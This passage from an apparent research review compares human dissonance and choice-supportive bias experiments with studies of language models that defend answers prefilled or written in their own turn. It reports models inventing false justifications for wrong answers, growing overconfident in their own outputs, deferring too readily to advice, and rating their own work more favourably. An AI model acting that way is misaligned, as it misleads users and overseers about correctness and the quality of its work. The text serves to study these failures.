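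The Harmon-Joneses also suggest that students blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 pandemic, that the essays were too long, and that a short filler task beforehand weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the pandemic should then have removed the effect of the essay too, and it didn't. They add that students had at most five minutes to write. They also argue that people are nearly always doing something before they act against their beliefs, so an effect that a filler task could erase would rarely occur outside a laboratory.

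The older evidence is too weak to outweigh the replication. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 essay experiments from more than fifty years and found a median of 13.5 participants per condition. Detecting an effect of typical size in social psychology would require about 86 per condition. None of the experiments except their own was preregistered. A new experiment in which the low-choice participants clearly felt they had to write the essay could still find an effect of choice, but for now there is little reliable evidence of one.

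### Choosing something and then liking it more

Dissonance theory also predicts that people will come to like what they chose and dislike what they gave up. In an experiment described in Brehm's 1956 paper *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, 225 female students rated eight products, such as a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on an eight-point scale. Most then chose one of two products to keep. Some chose between products they had rated closely, and others between products two or three points apart. Afterwards the students rated all eight products again.

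Among students who read no new information about the two products, those with a close choice raised their rating of the chosen product by 0.26 points and lowered their rating of the rejected one by 0.66, a spread of 0.92. After an easier choice, the spread was 0.62. The difference between these groups was too small to be reliable, but it was larger among students who had read a report on the good and bad points of each product, where the spread was 0.79 after a close choice and 0.11 after an easier one. Thirty students who received a product as a gift did not come to like it more. Psychologists call this a free-choice experiment, and it became a standard demonstration of dissonance.

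In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen proved that the design will show a spread even if nobody's preferences change. They assumed only that ratings and choices both reflect preferences and that ratings contain some error.

Suppose 100 people each rank poster A two places above poster B. Their tastes are stable, so when they rank the posters again, the average gap is still two places. But the first rankings were imprecise, and some people like B more than their ranking suggested. When asked to choose a poster, 75 people take A and 25 take B. Those who took A like it more on average, so their second rankings put it three places ahead, a shift of one place toward their choice. Those who took B now rank it one place ahead instead of two places behind, a shift of three places toward their choice. The average shift across all 100 people is 1.5 places toward the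 chosen poster, even though choosing only revealed their tastes and did not change them.

Brehm had left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. He checked their ratings and saw no cause for concern, because they too had moved towards the chosen product. But in the poster example, people who choose the lower-ranked item show the largest spread, so the movement Brehm saw could reflect either dissonance or selection.

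To separate the effect of choosing from selection, Chen and Risen had 80 people rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking and half after it, when the choice could no longer affect the ranking. The spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, with no reliable difference. In a second experiment, another 100 people believed they would definitely receive the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Choosing may therefore have some effect of its own, but much of the classic spread comes from selection.

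Chen and Risen apply the same reasoning to an experiment with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Children chose between two of three equally rated stickers, then between the one they had rejected and the third. They chose the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, whereas the experimenters had expected 50% if the first choice had no effect. But a child who prefers sticker A to sticker B can rank the three as ABC, ACB or CAB, and prefers B to C in only the first of these. The expected figure is therefore about one in three, even without any change of preference.

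Festinger describes an older experiment that selection doesn't explain so easily. High-school girls chose between two records. Their ratings of the records spread apart if they received only the one they had chosen, but not if they received both or were still waiting to find out what they would get. Since all the girls had made a choice, selection should have produced some spread in every group. Festinger doesn't report how many girls took part, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the result.

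Induced-compliance experiments mostly avoid the selection problem if nearly everyone writes the essay. But many researchers excluded students who refused or who argued for the wrong side, sometimes around a fifth of a group. If the excluded students were the most strongly opposed, the remaining ones will look easier to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues kept such students in their main analysis, and they found no effect of choice with or without them.

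### Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

If people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, they may infer their reasons the same way. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to why they did something. In one of their examples, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with whatever cause seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

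In 2005, researchers at Lund University in Sweden showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and readily explained choices they had not made. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the rejected photograph. The researchers called this choice blindness.

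People also act on the false choice. When later participants saw the same pairs again, they more often picked the face they had originally rejected, and they rated it as more attractive even when they saw it alone. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't readily apply here, because the experimenter decided which face would count as chosen, and the person had actually preferred the other one. So believing that one has made a choice can change a preference, at least for faces that a person has no strong feelings about. This procedure is the nearest human equivalent of prefilling a language model's turn.

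## What could tie a language model to what it has already said?

An experimenter can put an answer into a language model's turn, and the model may then defend it, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended photographs they hadn't picked. There are at least five possible reasons, and several could apply at once. The model may be continuing the text as text usually continues, treating its own answer as information about the question, or playing a character who has taken a position. It may also be copying how people in its training text handle failing projects, or have had little training in correcting itself openly.

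### Text that agrees with itself

Conditioning is the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions. In most of the text that a model learns to predict, later sentences agree with earlier ones. A writer who says a number isn't prime usually goes on to give its factors. Once a model has written that 10733 is not prime, a factorisation is a likely continuation, even though 10733 is prime.

A person who wrote that sentence and then found no factors would go back and delete it, so published text rarely shows a claim failing partway through. A model can't delete what it has written. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) describes a related difference. Words in human writing have to fit both what comes before and what comes after, whereas a generated word only has to fit what comes before, because the model then writes the rest to match.

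In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, and the third whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, although these questions take several steps to work out. They followed every wrong answer with an explanation. GPT-4, for example, supported its claim that 10733 was not prime by saying that the number was 3 × 3577, which is 10731. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 10733 was not divisible by 3.

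Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims when it saw them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models made these claims to stay consistent with the first word, since they apparently knew enough to avoid them. However, the percentages cover only false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well.

These are old models, and part of the problem was that they answered too soon. When Zhang and colleagues told them to think step by step first, they got every senator question right and at most 10% of the prime-number questions wrong. An error in the reasoning can still spread, but it often doesn't. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted an error into one step of correct chains of reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in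 45% of cases, corrected the error in 27%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%.

Past errors can also make new, unrelated ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier turns so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. The researchers scored only whether the model had added the latest number correctly to the previous total, so errors carried over from earlier turns did not count against it. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect.

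A model that makes more mistakes after its own earlier mistakes seems to be continuing a pattern in which the sums are often wrong. It isn't defending a position, since a wrong total on turn 40 doesn't support a wrong sum on turn 100. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the models worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Removing the history also helped models that didn't reason first, which fits the second explanation.

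Errors in a model's context can affect its later answers even if the model did not write them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models wrong draft solutions from a few strong open models and asked them to check each draft before solving the problem again. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten hard problems from one mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy dropped from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's barely changed. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without seeing the draft were. Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

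Initial confidence does not reliably protect a model from the influence of its earlier errors. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on a spatial-reasoning problem was almost unrelated to its accuracy on the same problem after two errors in its earlier turns (a rank correlation of 0.13). For Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73, so it mostly remained better at the same problems.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models corrected an error more often in a user's message than in their own turn. The simplest account of conditioning, in which a passage has the same effect whoever wrote it, doesn't explain this difference. But the role markers are also part of the text that a model conditions on. People in training data contradict each other more often than themselves, so a model that has learned this could treat the two cases differently without any sense of ownership.

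### Taking its own answer as evidence

A person who sees an expert make a choice learns something about the world, because the expert had reasons for it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how a model can wrongly apply this reasoning to its own choices. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns to predict these games rightly infers that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

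Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it then treats this choice as it would the expert's, it will predict a prize with certainty, although the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model must treat its choice as an intervention, which they write with a "do":

- P(prize in box 1 | the expert opens box 1) = 1
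- P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

A model can infer the causes of something it observes, but its own intervention is not evidence about the hidden fact, because it chose without knowing that fact. Only what happens next, such as a frog jumping out, provides evidence.

The same mistake can make a model overconfident in an answer. Suppose a model gives B a 40% chance of being the right answer to a question, and A the other 60%. The software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and it happens to pick B. The pick adds no information about the question, so B should stay at 40%. But suppose the model treats the "B" it reads as testimony from a source that is right 80% of the time. Such a source says "B" four times as often when B is true as when it is false, so the model multiplies the odds of B by four. If it then repeats its answer and counts the repetition as a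 second, independent source, it multiplies the odds by four again.

| | Odds of B against A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| After "B", treated as the model's own act | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| After "B", read as testimony | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| After a second "B", counted as independent | 32 to 3 | 91% |

If the software had picked A, the first misreading would have raised A from 60% to 86%. So whichever answer the software gives first gains support. The second step would be a mistake even if the first "B" had come from a real expert, because repeating an answer adds no information.

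Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated player had a model of an expert who usually pulled the best arm. In one of the three runs where the player treated its past choices as evidence, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although arm 1 was the best. In the three runs where it treated its choices as interventions, it mostly pulled arm 1 by the end. So few runs can only illustrate the effect. An observer would probably describe the player stuck on arm 3 as escalating its commitment, but it was drawing the wrong inference from its choices, not protecting its pride.

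*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to language models. Suppose a model is asked about a research paper and guesses that its author is called Maxwell. In the training text, people who named an author had usually seen the paper, so the name was good evidence of who wrote it. The model may then treat its own guess as equally good evidence and build on it. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the context already settles the question and large when it is ambiguous.

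An unsupported assertion can change a model's choice even when the model is confident. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid. They added a sentence in the model's voice saying that it had looked again and that its second-choice move was correct, without giving a reason. The model always switched when it had given the move it would otherwise have made less than a 70% chance at that point. When it had given that move at least 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. Switching at that level of confidence would be justified only if such assertions were right at least 95% of the time, which is a lot of trust to place in an unsupported sentence. However, conditioning could also explain the switches, since people usually make a move just after saying it is correct.

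Douglas and colleagues argue that further training on a model's own outputs corrects the delusion, because the model then learns what actually follows from its guesses. They prove this for an idealised case and demonstrate it in simple games, but did not test it in language models. The correction also requires the model to tell its own words from other people's. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, a post-trained Llama model could often report that someone else had written the start of its answer. But the model made the comparison only when it was about to report, so this doesn't show that it discounts its own guesses in ordinary replies.

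A model's earlier answer can also be evidence of what the right answer is. If the model reached it through long reasoning that is no longer in the context, the answer is the only remaining trace of that reasoning. The model is then like Baliga and Ely's forgetful investor, who can sensibly infer from a high starting cost that the project once looked good. Leaning towards the earlier answer would be reasonable in that case, so the worked example applies only when the answer was a guess.

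### Playing a character who has taken a position

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author in *The Persona Selection Model*. The model learns to write many characters during its first stage of training, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the user reads. On this view, the model treats an earlier answer as a fact about the character. If a character insists in chapter one that chess is a sport, the author will usually have that character say so again in chapter three.

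This differs from reading the answer as evidence about chess, because a model could write a character who stands by the claim that chess is a sport without raising its estimate that the claim is true. The character account also suggests another explanation for the running totals, which Sinha and colleagues mention. A history full of wrong sums belongs to someone careless, who will probably get the next sum wrong too.

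If the account is right, how firmly a model sticks to its answer should depend on the character it is playing. A proud expert would defend a mistake that a conscientious assistant would admit. *Written Once, Read Differently*, by the computer scientist Marcus Armstrong (2026), provides some relevant evidence. Armstrong gave 22 open models a question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed only in the inserted word. In 21 of the 22 models, that word changed the chance of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points.

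In one version of Qwen3, the direction of the effect depended on the role the model was given. When Armstrong told the model to answer as an adult taking an opinion survey, a first "Yes" made a second "yes" more likely for only 12% of the question pairs. When he described it as a helpful assistant, this happened for 81% of them. The internal representation of the first answer predicted the result under both prompts, but the model used it in opposite ways. That is roughly what the character account predicts, although in the five other models where he made this comparison, largely the same internal components produced the effect under both prompts.

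In three pairs of models, the first answer also had a reversed effect on more questions after post-training than before it. A reversal isn't necessarily inconsistent, since someone who calls chess a sport may well deny that it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong always placed the first answer in the model's own turn, so we can't tell from his results whether the same word from a user would have had a similar effect.

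The character account is also hard to test, since researchers can find a character to fit almost any behaviour. It is more useful when an experimenter specifies the character in advance. Anthropic says in its summary of its *persona selection model* that it is unsure how completely the account explains current assistants and whether it will still apply after longer and more intensive post-training.

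### Copying human accounts of pride and loss

Training text contains many stories of managers who can't admit a mistake and gamblers who try to win back their losses. A model could reproduce these patterns when a prompt resembles such a story, even if it has given no earlier answer. A description of the money spent and the person who approved it would be enough.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines where human-like biases in models come from. Researchers took two models that had completed only the first stage of training and post-trained each separately on two sets of instructions, producing four models. They compared whether the biases of these models followed the original model, which would mean they came mainly from the first stage, or the instructions, which would mean they came mainly from post-training. They concluded that the biases originate in the first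 stage and that later training modifies them. This fits the idea that models pick up biases from human writing, although learning to predict text could also create a bias that no writer described.

The closest thing to discomfort in the evidence on models is their emotional language. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon and reasons worse at those times. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage such expressions, and think the model is probably predicting how a person would react. But an expression of unease is dissonance only if the unease also drives a change of opinion.

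Training text also includes textbooks that describe Staw's experiment and advise readers to ignore sunk costs. A model that recognises the task may therefore give the textbook answer, even if it would behave differently in an unfamiliar story. Imitating training text can either reduce or produce escalation, depending on which texts the prompt resembles.

### Little practice at correcting itself openly

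Post-training can make a model more or less likely to take back what it has just written. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "hold on", in five widely used collections of example replies. The median reply in each collection contained none, and 95% of replies contained no more than one. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Since "but" has many other uses, real corrections in ordinary training data are probably even rarer than these words.

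Tsui argues that people write and prefer polished answers, so the training data contain few examples of someone making a mistake, noticing it and starting again. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training on such examples might reduce snowballing. This lack of practice leaves little to counteract conditioning when an error appears, though it doesn't itself pull a model towards its earlier answer.

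Rewards for correct final answers instead encourage a model to revise what it has said, because it scores better when it notices a wrong step and abandons it. Rewards for pleasing the user can also lead a model to change its answer, even a correct one, if it learns to give in whenever someone objects. Post-training can therefore help explain both excessive consistency and sycophancy.

### Matching the human mechanisms

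The explanations for human behaviour differ in how well they carry over to models.

| Human mechanism | Nearest counterpart in a model | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | Imitated expressions of distress | Poor: no evidence that relief drives the change |
| Self-perception | Own output taken as evidence, or as a sign of the character's views | Good |
| Self-persuasion | Conditioning on arguments the model has written | Good |
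| Reputation | Post-training that favours polished replies, or a character who wants to look consistent | Partial |
| Loss aversion | Imitated accounts of people facing losses | Poor: the model has nothing to lose |
| Waste avoidance | Imitated accounts of people who hate waste | Poor: the model has spent nothing of its own |

Bem's self-perception theory is the easiest to apply to language models, because it doesn't assume any discomfort. A model could take its earlier answer as evidence about the world if the question is one of fact, or about what its character thinks if the question is one of opinion. In Bem's account, an observer discounts praise from someone who was paid well to give it. A model making a similar inference should discount an answer if the context shows that someone else dictated it.

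Self-persuasion is at least as close a parallel. A student who has written arguments for higher fees has them in mind, much as a model's own arguments remain in its context.

In a private conversation, only the user will remember whether the model changed its mind. But Umphres and colleagues suggested that people absorb other people's standards and apply them even when alone. Post-training has a similar effect, because the preferences of the people who rated replies during training still shape replies that no one will rate.

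Loss aversion (the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain) and dislike of waste both depend on having something at stake. A prompt can include a statement that the model has spent $10 million, but the figure is only text. If a model escalates in response, imitation is the most likely of the five explanations.

### Observations that would separate the candidates

Deleting an earlier answer from the context should weaken the model's pull toward it whether the cause is conditioning, evidence or character, so deletion is a poor way to tell these explanations apart. Kumaran and colleagues' comparison between a visible answer and "xx" can show that seeing the answer matters, but not why. The changes in the table are better suited to distinguishing the causes.

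| Candidate | A change that should weaken the pull | A change that should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Replacing the answer with unrelated text of the same length | Saying that the answer is wrong or was picked at random |
| Own output as evidence | Saying that the answer was picked at random | Describing the model's character as proud or humble |
| Character | Giving the model the role of someone who readily admits mistakes | Saying that the character's first answer was a guess, if the character is stubborn |
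| Imitated human accounts | Giving the same odds without a story about money or managers | Removing the model's own earlier answer but keeping the story |
| Lack of practice at correction | Training the model on replies that contain visible corrections | Changing the topic of the question |

The random-pick test is the easiest of these to run. In the worked example, if the model had been treating "B" as testimony, telling it that a coin chose "B" should return it to 40%. If it stays near 73%, "B" is affecting the model in some other way. Cheng and colleagues' result already suggests such an effect, because a draft known to be wrong should count against its own conclusion, yet the models still produced solutions that resembled it.

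## Do models favour an answer because it is labelled as their own?

Language models often favour an answer that appears in their own turn, though the size of the effect varies widely and in some settings it reverses. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model was less than half as likely to switch answers if it could see its first one. The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. In Tsui's experiments, models recovered from an error much more often when it was in a user's message than in their own turn. Both results resemble choice-supportive bias in people. Some of the gap has more ordinary causes, such as random variation between attempts and the difference between answering a message and finishing one.

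### Showing a model its first answer

Kumaran and colleagues mostly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, using 2,000 of their two-option questions about latitude. It picked the right option about three-quarters of the time. They then asked again with advice from the fictitious second model, to which they assigned an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The second model's answer matched Gemma's, contradicted it or was blanked out, and Gemma could then keep or change its own answer.

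Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank or agreed with that answer. The table shows how often four models changed their answers after opposing advice, and the overall gap between the hidden and visible conditions. A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, did not follow the advice at all.

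| Model | Opposing advice, first answer hidden | Opposing advice, first answer visible | Gap across all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 15.3 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | 24.5 points |

GPT-4o changed its answer after opposing advice almost as often when it could see that answer as when it couldn't. Seeing the answer made the clearest difference when the advice was blank. With blank advice, GPT-4o switched 35.2% of the time when its answer was hidden and 0.7% of the time when it was visible.

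### Three controls

A model might repeat a visible answer without looking at the question again. To check this, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even, and in some runs they replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, so it was evidently still processing the question. It still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, but these rates average over every kind of advice, so misleading advice may account for some of those cases.

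Another possibility is that models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. The model still switched less when it could see its answer (17.2%) than when its answer was hidden (33.2%).

In the most important control, the second prompt said that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The model switched answers 31.3% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, a difference too small to be reliable. If any visible answer reduced switching equally, attributing it to another model should not have changed the result.

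The control has a weakness, because the new prompt included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning may partly explain why Gemma ignored the other model's answer. Even so, that answer was new evidence, and Gemma instead gave weight to its own earlier answer, which added little to what it could work out again.

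### Confidence without new evidence

The researchers adjusted the model's probabilities for the two options to match how often it was right, and treated the results as its confidence. When the advice was blank and the first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B's average confidence in that answer was almost exactly what it should have been. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 points too high, although it had learned nothing new. A model would make this mistake if it treated its own answer as new evidence.

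People do something similar. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which participants first made a two-way choice about the direction of a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their first choice heavily biased their estimates. One explanation is that people commit to a choice so they don't have to keep track of every possibility. This doesn't require pride or discomfort, so it could apply to a model more easily than Staw's self-justification could.

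### How far opposing advice moved the models

The same models that clung to a visible answer also gave too much weight to advice against it. Suppose a model is 80% confident in B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. If B is correct, the adviser will wrongly say A 30% of the time. If A is correct, the adviser will say A 70% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of B:

P(B, given that the adviser says A) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

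An ideal reasoner would lower its confidence by 17 points and keep B. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, averaged over all levels of advice accuracy. At that ratio, its confidence in B in this example would drop 43 points to 37%, and it would switch to A. The ratio was 3.40 for the larger Gemma and 2.44 for GPT-4o. All three models responded almost correctly to advice that agreed with them, with ratios between 1.08 and 1.26.

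We can also measure this by how confident a model must be to resist an adviser's opposing answer. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The table compares this rule with Gemma 3 12B's behaviour when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
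|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The prompt described the adviser as right half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two options. Gemma still usually adopted the adviser's answer unless it was at least 77% confident in its own.

When the first answer was visible, the two errors had opposite effects on confidence. After the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence about twice as far as it should have. In the example, confidence would fall by 34 points because of the advice and rise by 21 because the answer was visible, ending at 67%. This is close to the correct 63% only because the two errors nearly cancel. They did not cancel in GPT-4o, which was 25 points underconfident after opposing advice even when its answer was visible.

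Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential. But plain sycophancy should also make a model overreact to agreement, and these models barely did. Sycophancy also doesn't explain why the models were less likely to change their answer when they could see it.

### The same error in two places

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench measures whether a model recovers from an error, rather than whether it keeps an answer. Each problem comes in two versions. In one, the user's message contains a wrong answer or step. In the other, Tsui puts the same words at the start of the model's own turn and lets it continue. In one example, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected the user, but when the error was in its own turn, it stopped without correcting it.

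The blind spot is the share of a model's ability to recover that disappears when the error is in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn / accuracy after the same error in a user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time in the user version and 20% of the time in the other, its blind spot is 75%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even if the model seldom recovers in either version. On one set of problems, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 18.1% of errors in user messages and 2.0% of errors in its own turn, which is a difference of only 16 points but a blind spot of 89%.

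The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without a reasoning stage. The table shows the underlying accuracy for three kinds of error. Its last column gives the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Error | In a user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip on a trivial question | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
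| Error added to a school maths solution | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Error a model made on harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%. Most closed models don't allow prefilling, but Tsui could test two from Anthropic. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

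### Two remedies and a direction inside the model

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training data in which replies almost never contain a correction. To test this, he trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 replies from reasoning models, which often stop and correct themselves. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of these replies were about maths, yet the model improved on maths problems too, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

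On the school maths problems, recovery from errors in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Recovery from errors in user messages fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also narrowed the gap, but by much less. The experiment is good evidence that training can reduce the blind spot, but weaker evidence about what caused the blind spot, since training could help without reversing the original cause.

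Tsui also looked for the difference inside two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As a model processes each token, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error and took the average difference between the two versions of the problem. He calls this average difference the conversational-role direction. While the model was processing an error in its own turn, he shifted the activations along this direction to make them more like those for a user's message. Llama's recovery rate on school maths rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

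This is stronger evidence than a change in behaviour alone, because Tsui did not alter a word of the prompt. A direction that he computed from one set of problems also worked on the others. But it closed less than half of the gap on school maths, and applying it too strongly made Llama worse at the trivial questions. The direction could reflect either who made the error or where it appears in the conversation, because both differ between the model's turn and a user's message in his design. Tsui does not claim to have found a representation of authorship.

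Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% with no training. It hardly moved the activations along the role direction, so it must work in some other way. The most likely explanation is conditioning, since people who write "wait" usually go on to correct something. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the 89.3% figure does not measure whether the word also leads models to abandon correct answers. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) instead has the model review its work in a fresh session, but does not measure the blind spot.

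### Other explanations for the gap

When Kumaran and colleagues hid an answer, the software picked again at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives B an 80% chance both times. Its two answers will differ on 32% of questions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though its probabilities haven't changed. If the model can see its first answer, it can repeat it. Some of the drop in changed answers from 32.5% to 13.1% could therefore be a reduction in noise, which would be harmless because a new pick would be no more accurate on average than the old one.

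Noise can't explain everything, though. The confidence figures were also too high when the answer was visible, and they come from the model's probabilities, not the single answer the software picked. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, the model being tested had the same letter to repeat but switched as often as before.

The main worry about Tsui's benchmark is that an experimenter inserted the errors, often in places where the model would not have made a mistake itself. This is deliberate, because a model that corrects an error in a user's message must have the knowledge to correct it. But this design also selects errors that are easy for the model to spot.

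Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models had actually made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of problems. Tsui describes this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The change of role did not help with about nine in ten errors, probably because the models didn't know the right answer to most of those problems. Tsui did not have the models try again with the error still in their own turn, so some of the errors they caught may be due to the second attempt rather than the change of role.

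*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives another reason not to treat failed corrections as evidence that a model favours its own answers. A DeepSeek model that solved 94% of problems corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. A strong model makes few easy mistakes, so the errors it does make are likely to be hard to correct.

### Mentioning an error and fixing it

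Tsui's two versions also differ in that the model must interrupt itself to correct an error in its own turn, whereas an error in a user's message already calls for a reply. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed this difference by always asking the model to check its reasoning. They put a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among the model's own thoughts. In the other conditions, they repeated it word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled "memory". They then counted how often the model explicitly rejected it.

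In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes reliably raised the rate, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, never rejected false sums in its own thoughts, but it rejected 60% of those in a user's message and 86.7% of those in the memory block. Each figure comes from only 30 problems, which the researchers chose because the model had failed to correct the error when not asked to check.

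The final answers changed much less. Llama reached the right answer 70% of the time in the condition where it never mentioned the error, 80% after the user's message and 56.7% after the memory block. Neither difference from 70% was statistically reliable. So the role mostly affected whether the model pointed out the error, rather than whether it reached the right answer. Tsui did find a large gap in final answers, possibly because he didn't ask the models to check their work.

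Further tests on Qwen2.5 72B suggest that ownership is only part of the explanation even for pointing out errors. The model rejected 16.7% of false steps when they appeared once in its own thoughts, and 23.3% when they appeared there twice. Repeating the step in plain square brackets, with no role attached, raised the rate to 33.3%. Putting it in a system message gave 30.0% under a nonsense label and 70.0% under the label "memory". Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs a claim to be set apart as something it can name and reject. If so, the low rate for its own thoughts comes from having no practised way of referring back to them, rather than from a tendency to defend them.

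### Newer models and a result in the other direction

Most of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the assistants of late 2026. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including two slightly newer ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. The models tended to rate the same work more favourably when it was in their own turn than when it was in a user's message. The effect did not appear for every model on every task. For code, it was strongest when a model was rating code it had actually written, and it often vanished with another model's code. Experiments that use prefilled text may therefore underestimate how much models favour their own work.

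Khullar and colleagues told models that they had written the work in a user's message, and this hardly mattered. In a control, Kumaran and colleagues told a model that the first answer was not its own, which removed the whole effect. Telling a model who wrote something may be able to cancel a sense of ownership but not create one.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) is an exception, though it concerns a model's name and not its answers. It describes models that associated positive qualities with themselves more readily than with a rival. When a line in their instructions falsely identified them as the rival, the preference reversed in every case but one.

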